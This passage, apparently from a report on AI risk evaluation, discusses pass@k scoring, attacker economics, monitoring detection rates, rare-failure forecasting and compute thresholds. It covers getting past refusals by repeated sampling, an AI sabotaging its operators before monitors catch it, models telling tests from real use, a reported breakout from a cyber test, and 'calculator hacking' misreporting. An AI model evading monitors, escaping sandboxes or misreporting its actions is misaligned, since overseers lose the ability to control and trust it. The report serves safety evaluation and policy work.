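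Many attackers can also retry, so one success in 16 may be enough for them. For similar reasons, AISI argues that policymakers need estimates of the most a model can do, not its score at one fixed budget. In its example, a model that scores 5% and looks harmless could score 30% and cross a danger threshold just because the tester allowed more tokens.

Pass@12 is higher than the single-run score under the same conditions, but it is still not an upper bound, because better prompts, longer runs or a different harness could raise both. AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling", and OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound for this reason.

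The thresholds that these tests inform are vague about repeated attempts. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model "can" find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or "can" plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. The definition gives no success rate, number of attempts or budget. This omission would matter for a model that succeeded once in 16 runs, but it hardly matters for the two Astra models. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and AISI's results support that rating under almost any reading of "can".

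The objection to generous scoring is that readers cannot compare the results. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper from the security company Alias Robotics, contrasts its own fixed-budget test with the "best-of-k" figures in model cards. The objection is sound, because an agent that succeeds in 25% of runs on every challenge has a pass@12 of 97% and would seem to beat an agent with a pass@1 of 60% in a table that mixed the two measures.

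His alternative has the opposite weakness, because it gives each model only one attempt, five steps and no extended thinking on parts of Cybench, the set of hacking challenges. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2%, and Alias Robotics' own largest model solved 56.1%. Both models faced the same conditions, but five steps leave almost no room to recover from a mistake. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, a larger budget clearly helped Claude Opus 4.8 on the full Cybench challenges. The five-step ranking may therefore reverse with a realistic budget.

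Publishing the number of successes and runs for each challenge would address the complaint while keeping the generous score. Anyone could then calculate pass@1 for a comparison or pass@12 for a risk assessment. OpenAI already has these counts, because it runs each capture-the-flag challenge and range scenario 16 times. Publishing the time and tokens each success took would be just as useful, because readers could then work out what a run with less time or fewer tokens would have achieved.

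## Which measurement fits which threat

How much danger a test result implies depends on who might use the model and what they would lose if an attempt failed. A threat model describes who would do the harm, the steps they would have to complete and the resources they have. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, asks what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. An agent that greatly helps one actor can be nearly useless to another, so each threat needs its own measure.

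| Situation | Most suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Failures are cheap, unnoticed and easy to tell from successes | Pass@k with a large budget |
| A failure may expose the attacker | Chance of success before detection |
| The attacker has only one chance | Pass@1 under realistic conditions |
| Nobody can quickly check the result | Success rate of the answers people actually choose |
| AI agents do AI research | Cost per confirmed result |
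| An AI acts against its operators | Chance of success before detection, with monitoring switched on |
| Accidents happen in ordinary use | Failures per million runs, by severity |

### When failures cost almost nothing

Someone looking for security flaws in their own copy of a program can make as many attempts as they can afford, because nobody sees the failures and a working attack is easy to recognise. If an attempt costs $2 and a success is worth $10,000 to the attacker, attempts are profitable on average at any success rate above 1 in 5,000. An agent that succeeds once in 5,000 attempts would look harmless in most tests, because 100 runs would produce no success 98% of the time. For this reason, Cerruti argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that safety tests should estimate what an attacker could achieve with a larger but still economically rational budget.

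Repeating a harmful request can also get past a model's refusals. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
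|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the responses, and with 10,000 tries per request even a very accurate judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests even if every response were harmless. Olmo's low score suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, but some of the increase may still come from the judge's errors. Developers should test safeguards at stated numbers of attempts, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies.

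### When a failed attempt can expose the attacker

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt exposes the attacker and ends the attack. Suppose both stay the same and the attacker keeps trying until one of these things happens. An unnoticed failure, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d), puts the attacker back at the start, like a robot that recovers from a missed grasp. The chance S of success before detection is therefore S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × S, which gives:

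S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.2, S is 100% if defenders notice no failures, 33% if they notice half and 20% if they notice all of them. In the last case there is never a second attempt, so S equals pass@1.

| Success rate per attempt | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 100% | 96% | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| 60% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 75% | 60% |

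Weak defences work much better against unreliable agents than reliable ones. If defenders notice one failure in ten, they will almost always catch an agent with a 1% success rate before it succeeds, while an agent with a 60% success rate will almost always get through. Raising pass@1 from 1% to 60% would only save time and money for an attacker nobody is watching, but it would greatly improve the chances of one who has to avoid notice.

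AISI's hardest cyber range had no defenders, so its results belong in the column for d = 0. To estimate d, a tester could run the same attack with a security team watching and measure the share of failures the team notices. A break-in that the team stops before the attacker does harm should also count as a failure.

The formula covers one target. An attacker with a 20% chance against each of 20 organisations can expect four successes, as long as being caught by one does not end the campaign and the organisations do not warn each other.

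### When there is only one chance

Some attacks allow only one attempt, such as a fraud that depends on one phone call to a particular bank employee. Pass@1 is the right measure for these attacks, but only if the test resembles the real situation. The agent should have the same time, tools and information as the attacker would, and the tester should not report the best score from several settings.

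The right measurement also depends on whether the attacker can choose targets. Suppose an agent always succeeds against half of all targets and never against the rest. Its average pass@1 is 50%, which is the right figure for an attacker who has to take whatever target comes up. An attacker who can recognise the vulnerable targets and choose only those will succeed every time.

### Misuse that nobody can check quickly

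Retries help far less when a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a model answers a difficult technical question correctly in 30% of its responses, and a project needs right answers to five such questions. Someone who picks responses at random has a 0.2% chance of getting all five right. With the same model, and so the same pass@10, an expert who sees ten responses to each question and always recognises a right one has an 87% chance.

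This difference matters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for them. One covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The other covers well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, that could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Such a team can check much more of the model's advice, so pass@k is closer to what the team could achieve. For the less experienced group, a more informative test would give the task to people with that background and compare how many succeed with and without the model.

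Physical work also limits the number of attempts. If each attempt takes a month and has a 5% chance of success, a group with a year has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure also has a 10% chance of exposing the group, the figure drops to 29%. Question-and-answer tests of a model measure neither the delay nor the risk of exposure.

### AI agents doing AI research

An AI company can run thousands of experiments at once and discard the failures. For some of this work, such as making a training program faster, the company can measure whether a change helped. An agent with a low success rate can therefore still be valuable there, and the cost of each confirmed improvement is a better measure than reliability.

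One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the company's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Judging by METR's records, a successful run costs about 3% as much as human work. If failed runs cost the same and checking is free, an agent could stay within the cost limit by succeeding in 0.6% of its runs. If a person needs a tenth of the task's normal time to check each run, the agent would need to succeed in 2.6%. OpenAI's agents already do far better than that on real research tasks of a few hours.

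Those agents still don't meet the threshold, because to replace all the researchers they would have to do work that nobody can check easily. Retrying does little to help with such work, which includes deciding which questions to pursue.

The other way to meet Anthropic's threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, with automated research plausibly a major cause. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power would grow 81-fold in a year instead of the usual ninefold. This test measures what the research achieves, regardless of the success rate, but the evidence may come only after progress has sped up.

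Low reliability may also be temporary, because a company can train a model on its own best results. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It played against itself by searching through possible moves, then trained its neural network to choose similar moves without searching. After 40 days of repeating this, the network alone played at a professional level, with a rating of 3,055. With search, the program reached 5,185, far above any human. Ord is unsure whether the same process would take language models as far, but considers it most promising in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results.

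### An AI acting against its operators

Unlike a research agent, an AI that tried to sabotage its developer's work could be restricted, investigated or taken out of use after a single exposed failure. Anthropic's policy addresses irreversible sabotage, which, according to the policy, would generally have to go unnoticed.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a response. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a cyber test and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI temporarily stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, both because of the incident and because it had evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI now aims for its monitoring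 system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

Thousands of copies of the same model may be running at once, and a failed attempt by one, if caught, casts suspicion on all of them. If monitoring catches 1% of failed attempts, it has only a 5% chance of missing 300 in a row. This protects the company well against a model that rarely succeeds, but a model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding before anyone catches it. Testers therefore need to measure both how often the model succeeds and how often the company's real monitoring catches its failures, with that monitoring in place for both measurements.

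They also need to know how often a model would attempt sabotage, which is harder to measure because models can often recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled about 99% or more of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5% of those from real conversations. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested, so good behaviour in obvious tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

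### Rare failures among millions of runs

Accidents can happen without an attacker, and the number of runs can be very large. If an agent makes a serious error once in 10,000 runs, a million runs will produce about 100 such errors. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of showing no errors, and even a test of 10,000 has about a 37% chance. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an error.

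The acceptable error rate depends on the harm each error does, since a hundred misformatted dates are a nuisance but a hundred deleted databases could ruin several companies. Rabanser and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator's target is no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A million agents running day and night would reach a billion hours in about six weeks, so even that standard would allow roughly nine catastrophes a year.

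*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) warns that events nobody saw during development can become prominent once a model is widely used. Simply running more tests soon becomes too expensive. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), reliably estimating the rate of a 1-in-100,000 event may take about a million samples.

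### Forecasting failures from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures that don't appear in a small test. A request that has produced only safe responses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers estimated this chance for every request in a test, then extrapolated from the ten highest estimates to a much larger number of requests.

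Define Q(n) so that only one request in n has a chance of Q(n) or more of producing a harmful response. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor, a pattern that comes from the statistics of extreme events. Suppose Q(100) is 0.01% and Q(1,000) is 0.1%. Then −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.2 and 3.9, so Q(10,000) should be about 0.6% and Q(100,000) about 2%. A test of 1,000 requests can therefore give a warning about the worst request in 100,000.

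When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous request were that close, but some of the others were very far off. The method assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, which is doubtful when attackers adapt. The researchers also checked it only on sets of requests up to about a thousand times as large as the test, while popular models receive billions of requests a day.

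Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of a single request with fewer samples by drawing them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They weight each harmful response by how much less likely the real model is to write it. Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated risk is 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the real model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful. The method requires access to the model's internal workings. Harmless rewording of a request can also change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another.

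*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to train agents so that a small test better predicts their worst behaviour. That would help a company decide where to use an agent, though the agent's worst behaviour could still be terrible even if the company can predict it.

For everyday failures, OpenAI has compared its forecasts with what happened after release. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next response, and counted how often it misbehaved in various ways. The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 17 cases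 per million conversations, and the real figure was 352.

Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not fully match the real service, a mismatch OpenAI can partly fix. The limited number of simulated conversations is harder to overcome. A disastrous failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Developers can search for such failures directly, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding a failure does not provide an estimate of its probability.

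### Two shortcuts

People often argue that an agent is no threat because it fails in practice. This can be a good argument if failures expose the attacker or if the attacker can't recognise a success, but not if failures have no consequences for the attacker. An agent with a 3% success rate has a 74% chance of failing all ten runs of a test, but an attacker who can make 100 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The argument also fails if the attacker can put more resources into each attempt than the testers did.

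Passing a test does not by itself show that a model poses a threat, although some argue that it does. Under OpenAI's capture-the-flag scoring, a model that succeeds in one of 16 runs gets a pass@12 of 75%. If defenders would notice half of the failed attempts, a model with that success rate has only a 12% chance of succeeding before they detect it. The chance could be even lower if the test switched off safeguards that the attacker would face.

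The second argument is stronger when a model succeeds in nearly every run, as the two Astra models did in AISI's test, because retries and lucky selection then explain very little of the result.

Underestimating a model is usually a worse mistake than overestimating it, so it makes sense to take precautions before the evidence is complete. However, taking precautions does not mean the danger is already present.

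### What company safety frameworks assume

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify a token budget or number of attempts for its thresholds. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. This lets testers adapt to each threat, which a fixed number of attempts would not. But two companies could test similar models with very different budgets, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to meet the standard. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment and recommends that third parties judge the arguments.

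OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines its "High" and "Critical" ratings, deals with budgets more directly. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but to show that the model is below it, OpenAI would also need evidence that a larger budget or a better harness would not change the answer. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

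Such evidence takes time and money. AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget in cyber tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs are rising and that some testers get far less time with models before release.

### Crossing a threshold by spending more

Some laws decide which models need extra oversight by how much computation went into training them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. Ord argues that inference compute weakens these rules, because someone can make a model more capable after training just by using more computation each time they run it.

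In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. He cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute helps about as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, four tenfold increases would match an 81- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute, making the model equivalent to one trained with about 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP. Even the lowest value is above the EU threshold, though slightly below California's.

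Few people could afford large amounts of inference compute for everyday use, but someone planning a serious crime might need it for only a handful of tasks. Ord therefore expects heavy use of inference compute to make stolen or freely available models less valuable for large-scale use, while making some kinds of misuse easier. He also notes that extra inference compute helps most when a solution can be checked objectively. Biological misuse, one of his main examples, often lacks a quick check, so his argument about misuse is probably stronger for cyberattacks.

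The size of the effect is uncertain. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a response from a nonprofit research institute, reports that on certain benchmarks, models trained to reason at length do as well as ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute. That would lift Ord's example only to the EU threshold. Ord says that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that going further takes substantial research and engineering. Some models will therefore stay below a danger threshold no matter how much anyone spends.

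Ord wants to keep training thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar view emerging among researchers, who see the thresholds as useful for a first screening but insufficient on their own. Ord proposes a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference compute, although he admits this would make the rules less clear. He also proposes regulating models by what they can do when given a large inference budget. He thinks the EU could do this under its current law, but California could not.

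Regulators would still have to decide how large the budget should be. A programme with millions of dollars, like the one in Anthropic's definition, could spend far more on a single problem than testers can spend on a whole benchmark. Testers would have to estimate what the model could do with that much money from how its scores rise with spending. If scores have stayed flat over several doublings of the budget, more money probably won't take the model across the threshold. If scores are still rising at the largest budget testers can afford, they cannot rule out that more money would take it across.
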